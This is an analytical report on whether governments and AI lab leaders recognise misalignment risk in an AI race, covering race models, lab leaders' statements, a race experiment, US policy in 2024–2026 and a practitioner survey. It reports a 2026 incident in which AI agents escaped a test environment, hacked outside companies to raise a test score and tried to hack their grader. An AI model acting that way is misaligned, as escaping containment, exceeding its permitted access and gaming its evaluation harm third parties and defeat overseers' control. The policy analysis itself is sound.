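*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that know how risky each version of a technology is and can wait to use it until they understand it better. If the states are bitter rivals and the one behind is fairly capable, it may gamble on a dangerous version, so the risk can fall if it catches up. People who played a simplified race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also responded to their position in the race.

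*Safety Not Guaranteed* also finds that making a technology safer can lead states to take more risks with it, which offsets some or all of the improvement. Because this effect depends on what states believe, a state that wrongly thought a new technique had made its AI safe would also take more risks, but without any real improvement to offset them.

A different approach does without beliefs altogether. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, model developers who choose at each step between safe work and faster, unsafe work. All unsafe developers face the same probability of a disaster, and developers tend to copy strategies that have paid off for others. Han and colleagues calculate what happens when the main prize is close and unsafe work is one and a half times as fast:

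- If the probability of disaster is above about 78%, developers settle on safe work, which is also best for the group.
- If it is between about 33% and 78%, safe work would be better for the group, but developers drift into unsafe work.
- If it is below about 33%, developers settle on unsafe work, and the group does better that way because it gets the benefits sooner.

Han and colleagues conclude that regulators need to know which of these situations they are in. A regulator that put the risk at 30% when it was 60% would encourage speed when it should be slowing developers down. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) uses the same basic model but varies who competes with whom. It finds that unsafe development is less common when some developers have many more connections than others. The probability of disaster is still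 the same for everyone.

Assuming that developers learn by imitation makes sense when setbacks are common and other developers survive to see them, but it is a poor guide to how states would treat a disaster that has never happened. A strategy with a small chance of losing control of AI will look successful every year until it fails, and that failure may leave nobody to copy a safer strategy.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that beliefs about the danger matter at all. Tan models two racers deciding when to deploy AGI, with nearly the whole prize going to whoever is first. A disaster would ruin both racers, whoever caused it, so each counts the same loss whether it deploys or waits, and the loss doesn't affect its choice. Racers may deploy even when they expect to lose by it, and Tan finds that this happens under a wider range of conditions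 as the disaster becomes worse. In a race like this, a government that learned the truth about misalignment would have no reason to slow down.

The cancellation holds only if waiting doesn't reduce a racer's exposure to disaster. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, waiting does reduce it. In the earlier example, a follower that holds back lets a leader with safety of 0.6 win, whereas overtaking would mean winning with safety of just under 0.3. So the disagreement is partly about how the follower sees its rival. Fear of misalignment is a reason to hold back if the follower thinks the leader will be more careful than it would be, but if it thinks the leader is just as reckless, holding back gives up the prize without making anyone safer.

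Other models suggest that the size of the danger can restrain racers. Tan describes a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of being first. He attributes the difference from his own result to timing, since their model concerns the choice before a race begins and his concerns a race already under way. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), low risk sustains perpetual racing between two firms in a model by Fudenberg and Koh, and high risk rules it out. If that holds for states, it matters a great deal whether a government mistakes a high risk for a low one.

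Whether misjudged risk matters can also depend on how bad a state thinks defeat would be. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) treats decisive defeat by a rival as no better than a nuclear war or a takeover by misaligned AI. The paper acknowledges that this is probably unrealistic, since states would likely prefer being conquered by people to being destroyed by AI. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, the assumption sets enmity at 1. The leader's safety is then already down to Δ, so a follower's misperception can't make things any worse. Anyone who models the race as totally hostile will therefore miss the harm a careless follower does.

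Discounting future losses can have much the same effect as underestimating risk. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by racing whatever the other does. It points out that domination by a rival is an immediate danger and misalignment a later one. A government that cared much less about later losses could accept its scientists' risk estimates and still race like one that greatly underestimated the risk.

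Some models include beliefs about the danger. *A Theory of International AI Coordination* (2018) bases each state's choice on the benefits and harms it perceives, so two states could weigh the same danger differently. But it assumes that each state knows the other's preferences perfectly, so neither can overestimate how well its rival understands the danger. Tan's paper includes a case he calls the "Saviour Trap", in which racers hold different beliefs, which the model takes as given.

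*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models two states that each decide whether to race to superintelligence or pause. Roussel and colleagues write that states act on how bad they think losing control would be, which may differ from how bad it would actually be. If it seems bad enough, both pause, and if it seems mild enough, both race. Between these extremes, each may be willing to pause only if it trusts the other to do the same, or a cautious leader may pause while the follower races. In that last case, the follower races because it is behind, not because it sees less danger. Both states consider losing control equally bad, and racing carries the same 15% risk of catastrophe for both. Roussel and colleagues base that figure on surveys of AI researchers, so they in effect assume that governments see the risk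 roughly as researchers do.

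## What AI lab leaders believed and how they acted

In most models of the AI race, developers know how dangerous the technology is. Among real developers, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic come closest to that description, so their record shows how racers who see a risk respond to it. They or their co-founders wrote about the danger years before their products were powerful, but they still competed with one another.

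### Early warnings

Shane Legg founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. In 2011 he told an interviewer that AI was his greatest worry for the century, just ahead of an engineered disease. He thought the chance of human extinction soon after machines reached human-level intelligence might be 5% or 50%, and added that nobody had a good estimate.

In February 2015, ten months before he helped found OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He had misalignment in mind, since he thought such a machine was more likely to wipe people out while pursuing some other goal than to hate them. That May, he gave Elon Musk, who became a co-founder of OpenAI, a reason to enter the race despite this danger. He wrote that people would almost certainly build AI anyway, and that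 it would be better if someone other than Google built it first.

Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, started working on AI in 2014. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls that he soon saw serious risks and wondered whether to work on AI at all. He wrote this many years later, when he led a company with an interest in seeming principled from the start. But in 2016 he and several colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper about accidents that happen when designers give a machine the wrong objective. For example, a cleaning robot might knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way. So he understood misalignment well before he and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021.

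Amodei says he believed the risk depended on how people built AI, rather than being a fixed probability, so a careful company could lower it for everyone by setting an example that others felt pressure to follow. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and admits that it works best for a company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company leading by example draws its rivals into the race to superintelligence as well as better safety practices. In the 2013 race model, a team has a reason to let a rival win if the rival will be more careful. Altman preferred OpenAI to Google, and Amodei wanted Anthropic to set the standard. If each founder believes he is the careful one, none of them has that reason to hold back.

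In May 2023 Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement doesn't specify how AI might cause extinction, so someone worried only about terrorists with engineered viruses could have signed it too. Leaders' risk estimates can be just as broad. In an interview that year, Amodei put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10 to 25%, but he included misuse and conflict between people as well as faults in the AI itself.

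None of the three companies stopped training larger models after the statement. Two months earlier, an open letter had asked laboratories to pause such training for six months. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei explains that a pause made little sense to him then because he didn't know what anyone would do with the time. The models of 2023 couldn't deceive people or act on their own to any significant degree, and he compares studying their alignment to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. A developer that believes in the danger can therefore keep going even without a rival, because it thinks delay would achieve nothing. That belief also suits a company's commercial interests. Musk signed the open letter and founded his own AI company, xAI, the same year.

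In the summer of 2022, Anthropic finished a first version of its chatbot, Claude, but didn't release it, partly to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March.

### Leaders who disagreed

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025 and a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, knew the argument that AI could threaten humanity and rejected it. In 2023 he told the BBC that such fears were "preposterously ridiculous". He argued that a wish to dominate doesn't come with intelligence, and that engineers need not build one into a machine. He also thought it was too early to worry, because nobody had invented human-level AI, and compared the problem to making a jet engine safe in 1930.

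The first argument doesn't rule out Altman's 2015 scenario, in which a machine with no wish to dominate harms people while pursuing another goal. The second is harder to dismiss, and it resembles Amodei's reason for thinking a pause in 2023 would be pointless. But Amodei thought the danger was coming and that better models would make it possible to study, while LeCun expected engineers to deal with it as they went along, as they had with aircraft. A state that took LeCun's view would be discounting the risk.

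Even within one company, leaders can't be assumed to share one belief about AI risk. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, said in a 2017 broadcast that people who spread doomsday scenarios about AI were being irresponsible. By July 2025 he was openly pursuing superintelligence. He wrote that it would raise new safety concerns which Meta would have to manage rigorously, but didn't say whether these included losing control of it. A year later Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed a public letter warning that AI might advance beyond people's ability to control it.

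### Calls to slow down in 2026

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes Amodei's January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, as a warning of "real danger" that superhuman intelligence would do civilisation-level damage unless people intervened quickly and well. But Amodei also writes in the essay that his concerns could turn out to be moot and that he doesn't mean to claim they are even likely.

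By June his company had a more specific worry, recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system could design its own successor without people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company was handing over a growing share of AI development to AI systems, and that this could lead to such a system. That hadn't happened yet, but Anthropic thought it might increase the risk of humans losing control. The company still wouldn't pause alone. According to Quartz (2026), it argued that a pause by one laboratory would only change who was in the lead, and that a credible slowdown would need several well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and check on each other.

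On 28 July, employees of the leading laboratories made a similar case in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The letter, which thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, had 1,224 signatures by the next day. The signatories warn of "a real risk" that AI development will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results, and say that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown, but don't ask anyone to slow down yet.

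Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter, and both their companies endorsed it. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures by 2 August, including that of Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a rival company. According to an early tally in thezvi's post, about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed. thezvi points out that people could sign without endorsing any particular view of the risks, so the letter is better evidence that people inside the race feel unable to leave it than of how dangerous they think AI is. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed, wrote that no actor was willing to stop unilaterally.

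In September some leaders went further than the letter. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quotes Pachocki's view that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Devor, in *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet ‘swarm’ threat*, relays a Bloomberg report that Altman had told his staff OpenAI was open to slowing down but that he worried competitors wouldn't coordinate. The day after that report, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposes three steps:

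1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

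Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Altman agreed that the industry needed to slow down and said OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Hassabis and Musk also expressed support. But Musk thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

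Some of what the leaders said may have been self-interested. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed slowing down. A limit on everyone's speed would suit a company that was already ahead. But self-interest can't explain everything the leaders said, because Altman and Legg gave their warnings when they had no lead to protect. Letting in outside evaluators is better evidence of concern than an essay, because it also exposes a company to embarrassment. But thezvi reports that the laboratories have given evaluators less than the full access they promised, because they also want to protect their trade secrets.

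### The break-in at Hugging Face and the pauses that followed

Amodei's two reasons for writing were recursive self-improvement and a break-in by OpenAI's AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July. The agents had escaped a locked testing environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

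Amodei describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. He feared that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He also wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. Musk suggested keeping new capabilities from the public, but this would not have prevented the OpenAI break-in, because the agents escaped from an internal test.

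Altman said the security breach was the first he had felt "viscerally", and that it forced OpenAI to pause training its models. Eleven years earlier, he had called this technology perhaps the greatest threat to humanity. The embarrassing breach seems to have slowed OpenAI more than his belief in the danger had over the previous decade.

His earlier beliefs may have affected how he responded. A company that saw only a security lapse could have repaired the testing environment and continued training. Stopping the training makes more sense if the problem might lie in what the agents had learned to pursue. But Alberto mentions that such hacks could instead result from ordinary negligence, and a company worried about its reputation might also have paused. In June, before OpenAI disclosed anything, Anthropic had set out what a credible slowdown would require, but Amodei didn't call for one until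 September. Awareness of the danger seems to have led to warnings before the break-in, but to a halt in OpenAI's training only afterward.

A later delay at Anthropic is a better test of whether awareness is enough. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the company delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work. Amodei said that no incident had prompted this. If so, Anthropic slowed down because of a danger it expected rather than one it had just seen. But the delay came in the autumn after the Hugging Face break-in, which he had named as one of the two things that changed his mind. Anthropic was also ahead, and in the 2013 model a larger lead lets a team take more precautions without losing.

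Anthropic also did much less on its own than it wanted the law to require. Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period for itself. A company that races despite knowing the risk would be expected to act this way, accepting a longer delay if its rivals had to wait too.

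### An experiment with people who knew the risk

Researchers can't observe how OpenAI would have developed under a less worried founder, but they can run a small experimental race and vary the danger. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analyses data from 338 people recruited online, who each played a company racing against one other participant to develop a technology.

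In every round, each player chose to develop the technology either safely, which moved them forward one step, or unsafely, which moved them one and a half steps and usually earned them more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after each round from the fifth onwards it had a 20% chance of ending. The player who went furthest won a £2 bonus. But a winner who had played unsafely could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of this rose with the share of rounds they had played unsafely, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. To make sure players understood the risk, the experiment required them to pass a comprehension test and showed them their current risk throughout.

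The payoffs show why a player who understood all this might still take risks. If each player makes the same choice in every round, a player's average earnings from the race are:

| Player's choice and rival's choice | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe against safe | £1.18 | £1.18 | £1.18 |
| Unsafe against unsafe | £1.22 | £0.54 | £0.14 |
| Unsafe against safe | £2.19 | £0.97 | £0.24 |
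| Safe against unsafe | £0.11 | £0.11 | £0.11 |

When the maximum risk is 60% or 90%, a player does best by matching the rival's choice to be safe or unsafe. Two players who each expect the other to be unsafe can therefore take risks that leave them both worse off.

People played unsafely about 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted safer play at 90%. In the 90% group, a typical winner therefore faced roughly even odds of losing everything. The researchers then added a group with a maximum risk of 10%, which played unsafely 64% of the time. This difference may have little to do with risk, because the groups took part at different times and 69% of the 10% group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group. After they adjusted for nationality and other personal characteristics, the difference was no longer statistically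 significant.

Participants who preferred riskier gambles were also no more likely to play unsafely. Before the race, each had chosen one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed payment to a coin toss between almost nothing and a much larger sum.

The rival's last move was a better guide to what a player would do. In the main analysis, the odds that a player would choose the unsafe option more than doubled if the rival had just done so. Anthropic's release of Claude after ChatGPT fits this pattern. The evidence that falling behind made people take risks is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It applies to players who had just finished a round in which both sides played safe, and it is statistically significant only when the analysis accounts for players' first-round choices. For players who had just taken a risk while their rival played safe, the estimate is slightly in the opposite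 direction. The researchers hadn't planned to test either pattern, and they caution that their results don't establish cause and effect. In the analysis they had planned, the effect of the rival's last move narrowly misses significance. Everyone in the experiment had a rival, so it can't show how many risks people would have taken without one.

The most important result for whether states see the danger is that players raced no faster at a 60% risk than at a 90% risk. If governments behaved the same way, correcting one that mistook a 90% risk for a 60% risk would not slow it down. Lab leaders' behavior suggests something similar with far more at stake, since leaders who feared extinction competed for years and said that they couldn't stop alone. Convincing a government that misalignment is dangerous might therefore be necessary to slow it down, but not sufficient.

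The experiment can't show how often this would be true of states. Its players had none of their own money at stake, and a setback hurt only the winner, who lost at most a few pounds earned in the race. A misaligned AI could kill the citizens of both the winning and losing states, which might make a government far more cautious than someone playing for a £2 bonus. But a player who lost the race only earned slightly less money, while a government might fear conquest, which could make it more reckless. The players also decided alone, in about twenty minutes, and saw both the exact risk and every move their rival made. A cabinet has months to argue and advisers who disagree, and it may not learn how fast its rival is moving until much later.

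## What United States leaders and security officials believe

American presidents and their advisers have warned about dangerous AI for several years, but have usually meant what criminals, terrorists or China might do with it. They have mostly mentioned misalignment in a phrase or two, or because an interviewer asked.

### From Biden's memorandum to Claude Mythos Preview

In October 2024 President Biden signed the country's first national security memorandum on AI, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The Record's *White House unveils plan for US government to keep its edge* presents it as an effort to keep the United States' advantage over China by getting more federal agencies to use AI. Biden also asked the American AI Safety Institute to test advanced models if their developers agreed. The planned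 tests mainly covered forms of misuse. According to the American Institute of Physics, the institute would test for risks involving cyberattacks, biological agents and chemical weapons, while the Department of Energy would test for nuclear risks.

The institute was also supposed to find out whether a model could act maliciously by itself. This comes closer to misalignment, although a hostile government could order an AI to do the same thing. Liang (2024), in *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*, reports that Biden repeated that a human should always be "in the loop" for decisions on using nuclear weapons. That rule would limit the damage a misaligned system could do, but someone who worries only about AI making mistakes would have just as much reason to support it.

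In February 2025, a month after Donald Trump returned to the presidency, Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future. He added that safety concerns had not all disappeared. The only dangers he described at any length were foreign adversaries' misuse of AI to censor and spy on people, and regulation that might hold American companies back. Nothing in the speech showed that he had ever considered misalignment.

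In May, Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the work of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher whom Douthat had interviewed earlier. Kokotajlo had helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which companies race to build superintelligence and, in one ending, a misaligned AI wipes out humanity. Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, which could leave Americans at the mercy of Chinese AI.

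Vance reasoned like a racer in the 2013 model, weighing the danger of a disaster against the danger of a rival's victory, so he was aware of misalignment risk. He did not say how likely he thought it was, and he could have been discounting it and answering a hypothetical question politely. But he left open the possibility of a pause, and someone certain that the risk was imaginary would have had no reason to do that.

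In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, issued a military AI strategy that ranks the risks of moving too slowly above those of "imperfect alignment". He told officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war. He warned throughout of losing a race, and the Department of War (2026) told its officials under the heading "Speed Wins" to expect a race in military AI for the foreseeable future. Hegseth wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. He listed testing and certification among the areas where officials had to clear obstacles to rapid deployment, and gave a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" the power to waive any requirement that wasn't in law.

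These orders concern how the military uses AI, since private companies build the models. Haste at the Pentagon can't directly make OpenAI's training less careful. But the agent that ran past its coin showed that a misaligned system can pass every test until conditions change, and 30 days is a short time to test a model under battlefield conditions.

The tone changed in the spring, after Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview. People in industry and government saw the model as an unprecedented cyberweapon that could break into government databases, banks and health systems, according to the Los Angeles Times. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, American officials quietly discussed reviving talks with China on an emergency channel for AI. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said he had urged the incoming Trump team to continue those talks, but that its view was "far more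 laissez-faire". He thought this had "all changed in the past few weeks".

How much had changed is debatable. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the same newspaper that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China about governing AI, because they saw a winner-take-all race. Mythos alarmed officials mainly because of its skill at hacking. An emergency channel could help with a runaway AI, but it could also help two governments avoid a war after a cyberattack by people. The alarm over Mythos is good evidence that officials had started to see AI as a serious danger, but much weaker evidence that they were worried about misalignment.

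### Two orders in June 2026

Trump's first formal response was an executive order on 2 June, which treats powerful models as tools for hackers. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) says the government will work with developers on a voluntary arrangement for early access to certain advanced models. The law firm McDermott's briefing *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026) explains that developers would share these models with the government up to 30 days before other partners could use them. Trump also told the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, and ruled out using the order to create a compulsory licence for new models.

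This order addresses the danger of misuse, so agencies will use a classified benchmark of hacking ability to identify the models it covers. Coverage will therefore depend on how well a model hacks, however well or badly it behaves, and a badly misaligned model that was mediocre at hacking could escape attention.

Three days later Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced Biden's memorandum. GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes its aims as speeding up military and intelligence use of AI and protecting the systems from foreign theft and manipulation. But Trump also required that any AI these agencies adopt be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and the last two requirements are close to the subject of misalignment. The memorandum defines steerability as the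 ability to shape a system's internal behavior so that it pursues chosen objectives, which is roughly what most researchers mean by alignment. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. Trump told agencies to prioritize research on all four qualities.

Somebody in the White House evidently understood that an AI might pursue the wrong objectives, but it is less clear that anyone there thought this could lead to a catastrophe. Trump wanted the research so that AI could fulfil "mission requirements", and a general can want a steerable model simply because he wants equipment he can control. The definition of "AI incident response" covers degraded performance and lost or leaked data, with technical malfunctions and adversarial attacks as examples. It fits poorly with an agent that works well and loses no data but is quietly doing something its operators never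 asked for.

Trump's memorandum is more specific about keeping control of AI models with the government rather than the companies that build them. Agencies must ensure that no company or adversary can disable or materially change an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. Anthropic's contract talks with the Pentagon had broken down early in 2026 after the company refused the Pentagon's wishes on autonomous weapons targeting and domestic surveillance.

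### Trump's "hoax" and his "moderate regulations"

In September, after the summer's break-ins by AI agents and Amodei's call for a slower pace, Trump dismissed the growing concern about AI as a "hoax" and named losing to China as the danger. The Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* reports that he also posted that only China was happy about a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

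He may have been calling runaway AI a hoax, or he may have meant the opposition to data centres, which he had accused China of encouraging. In the same week he wrote that the only protection people needed from runaway AI was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". This suggests that he knew about the danger and thought he could handle it, which would make him a discounting racer. He could also have been more worried than he admitted. The newspaper reports that advanced models had "spooked" parts of his administration, and that over the summer the administration had come to accept a loose federal framework for releasing them. None of his posts suggests that he had examined the case for misalignment risk and found a fault in it.

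Vance sounded uneasy that month as well, but about certain uses of AI and the habit of treating it as a person. Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) quotes him telling a Christian podcaster that there was "some really, really weird spiritual dark energy" around some uses of AI. Someone could hold that view strongly and still believe that every AI system does exactly what its developers intend.

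On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The administration now uses "Super Intelligence" for AI of every kind, so the accord's title doesn't show which danger the signatories had in mind. An auditor might check whether a company watches its own agents for signs of misalignment, or only whether it keeps spies away from its models. The accord shows that Trump would accept some outside checking as long as no law required it.

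By November he was speaking more warmly about safety and was more willing to regulate, though his view of the race had not changed since September. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, he announced "joint guardrails" and told a Fox News correspondent that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but he would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". Frudd (2026), who reports these remarks for The Epoch Times, also quotes him as saying that "whoever wins SI wins", almost exactly what he had posted in September.

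Trump didn't say what dangers the regulations should protect people from. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was more specific, saying the two presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. This limit on how armies use AI would be sensible even if every system were perfectly aligned.

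Bessent also said that the United States had to stay ahead because any AI-based attack "comes from these, the Chinese models", and that the best defence was for American laboratories to remain at the frontier. Four months earlier, OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face without being told to, in the year's best-known attack of that kind. Bessent may have been thinking only of attacks that people order, which would exclude this one.

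The omission matters because faster American development looks like protection if Chinese models are the threat, but makes the threat worse if American models might be misaligned. A government can sincerely believe it is making its citizens safer while taking away the time its laboratories would have needed to find a fault in their models.

### Views in Congress

Some members of Congress have gone much further on loss of control. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, has a bill called the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. He was advised on it by ControlAI, a non-profit that works on the risk of human extinction from AI. Its American director, Connor Leahy, told the Los Angeles Times that people can't control today's AI and that it keeps getting more powerful. He thinks the point of no return will most likely come when AI systems can improve themselves. His argument about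 misalignment and loss of control applies whether an American or a Chinese company builds the system. The bill from Hawley, a Republican, and Blumenthal, a Democrat, also mentions loss of control, but defines it broadly enough to include much smaller failures.

Most of the other recent proposals are about who gives the orders. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes three bills that followed Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, introduced by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, Senator Elissa Slotkin and a bipartisan group of House members. Each would write Anthropic's restrictions on military AI into law. In July the Senate Armed Services Committee approved language that bars AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. According to Frudd, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two more bills in June to preserve human judgement and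 skills in war, and neither has passed.

These bills address the danger that a government might let machines kill people or use AI to watch its own citizens. Legislators could support all of them without believing that an AI will ever have aims of its own. The bills could still help if one did, because requiring a person's permission to fire would limit the harm a misaligned system could do.

After the break-in at Hugging Face, the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee, one from each party, asked OpenAI for a briefing. The subcommittee would have been just as interested in an attack by ordinary criminals, so the request is weak evidence of what its members thought had gone wrong.

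### A survey of security practitioners

Elected leaders are a small part of the American state, and they choose their words for voters and foreign governments. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed 111 national security practitioners and experts for the Institute for Security and Technology between 30 April and 15 July 2026. They kept the answers confidential to learn what respondents think when nobody will quote them by name.

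Of the respondents, 87% were serving or had served in the American government, with a median of ten years' experience. Among these, 47% had worked in the defence department, 36% in the State Department, 33% in the president's executive office and 21% in the intelligence agencies. They included retired generals and former under secretaries. Most expected AI to match human knowledge and intelligence in all domains before long, with a median best guess of 2032.

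Survey respondents estimated the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median estimate was 33%, and 87% of respondents said 10% or more. The middle half of the estimates ranged widely, from 15% to 75%, and tended to cluster towards the two ends of that range. The median therefore falls between a group that thought loss of control fairly unlikely and another that thought it more likely than not.

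The Institute for Security and Technology's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), states that 33% of respondents "expected" AI to operate beyond human control "with no way to regain it". In the survey report, 33% is the middle estimate of the event's probability, not the share of respondents who expected it. The report's account of this finding also says only that AI "operates outside human control". An agent that escapes for a weekend before engineers shut it down might count under that wording, but would not under the press release's.

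Other answers suggest that respondents were imagining something less severe than human extinction. Only 26% gave a probability of 10% or more to an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050, and a majority put the chance of AI-driven extinction within 50 years below 1%. If the same people answered both questions, at least three in five gave a probability of 10% or more to loss of control but not to catastrophe, although the catastrophe question covers a longer period. They may have imagined something like a computer worm that nobody can remove completely but most people never notice. In Stix and colleagues' terms, much of this worry would be about deviation or bounded loss of control.

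In the survey's most quoted result, 61% of respondents put the risk of a catastrophe by 2050 at or above the level they thought people should tolerate for the economic and strategic gains from leading in AI. The survey asked about expected and tolerable risk in separate questions, and respondents chose from ranges of probability.

Only 56 of the 111 gave a definite answer to both questions, so the 61% amounts to about 34 people. The results for those 56 were:

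| Estimated risk compared with acceptable risk | Share of the 56 | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| In a higher range | 45% | 25 |
| In the same range | 16% | 9 |
| In a lower range | 39% | 22 |

A respondent in the middle row might have put the risk slightly below their limit, since two different numbers can fall in the same range. Fewer than half clearly expected more risk than they would accept, although a chart title in the report says most did. Many of the missing respondents were unsure, as 24% of those who answered the question about acceptable risk said they were too uncertain to name a limit. The largest group, 35%, would accept less than a 1% chance of catastrophe, while 12% would accept 20% or more.

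The 61% could also include people who were worried only about bioweapons, not misalignment. A terrorist who used AI to design a virus that killed 10 million people would have caused the kind of catastrophe the question describes.

When respondents ranked threats to national security, 72% put adversarial misuse, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, in their top three, more than any other threat. Automated disinformation came next at 51%, followed by security weaknesses in AI systems and people gradually ceding agency to AI, at 39% each.

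Ceding agency is the closest of these to loss of control, but it can happen without misalignment. The top concern about bringing AI into the armed forces, which 62% of respondents put among their top three, was that it would speed up decisions beyond what human commanders could follow. That can also happen without misalignment. In Gruetzemacher's division, both are accidental rather than adversarial losses of control.

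A ranking also measures something different from a probability. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-three chance of AI escaping control might still rank it fourth, because an AI-assisted attack on the power grid seems certain to come sooner. The 39% is therefore consistent with the 33%, though it suggests that most practitioners would not bring up loss of control first.

The clearest references to misalignment come from written comments. A few respondents considered it an underrated danger and described systems that behave unexpectedly because their objectives are wrong. One worried about "what redundancies AI silently eliminated" and which human skills had wasted away. Others thought a true loss of control was fairly unlikely, or argued that people can manage a system that has no will of its own. The second argument resembles LeCun's and has the same weakness.

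Respondents also split evenly, 39% to 39%, over whether reliable warning signs would precede human-level AI. Forty-two people, most of them cybersecurity experts, answered an optional part of the survey. None was highly confident that operators could regain control of an AI that exceeded its intended scope in cyberspace, and about half said this depended entirely on how the system was built.

### How far the survey can be trusted

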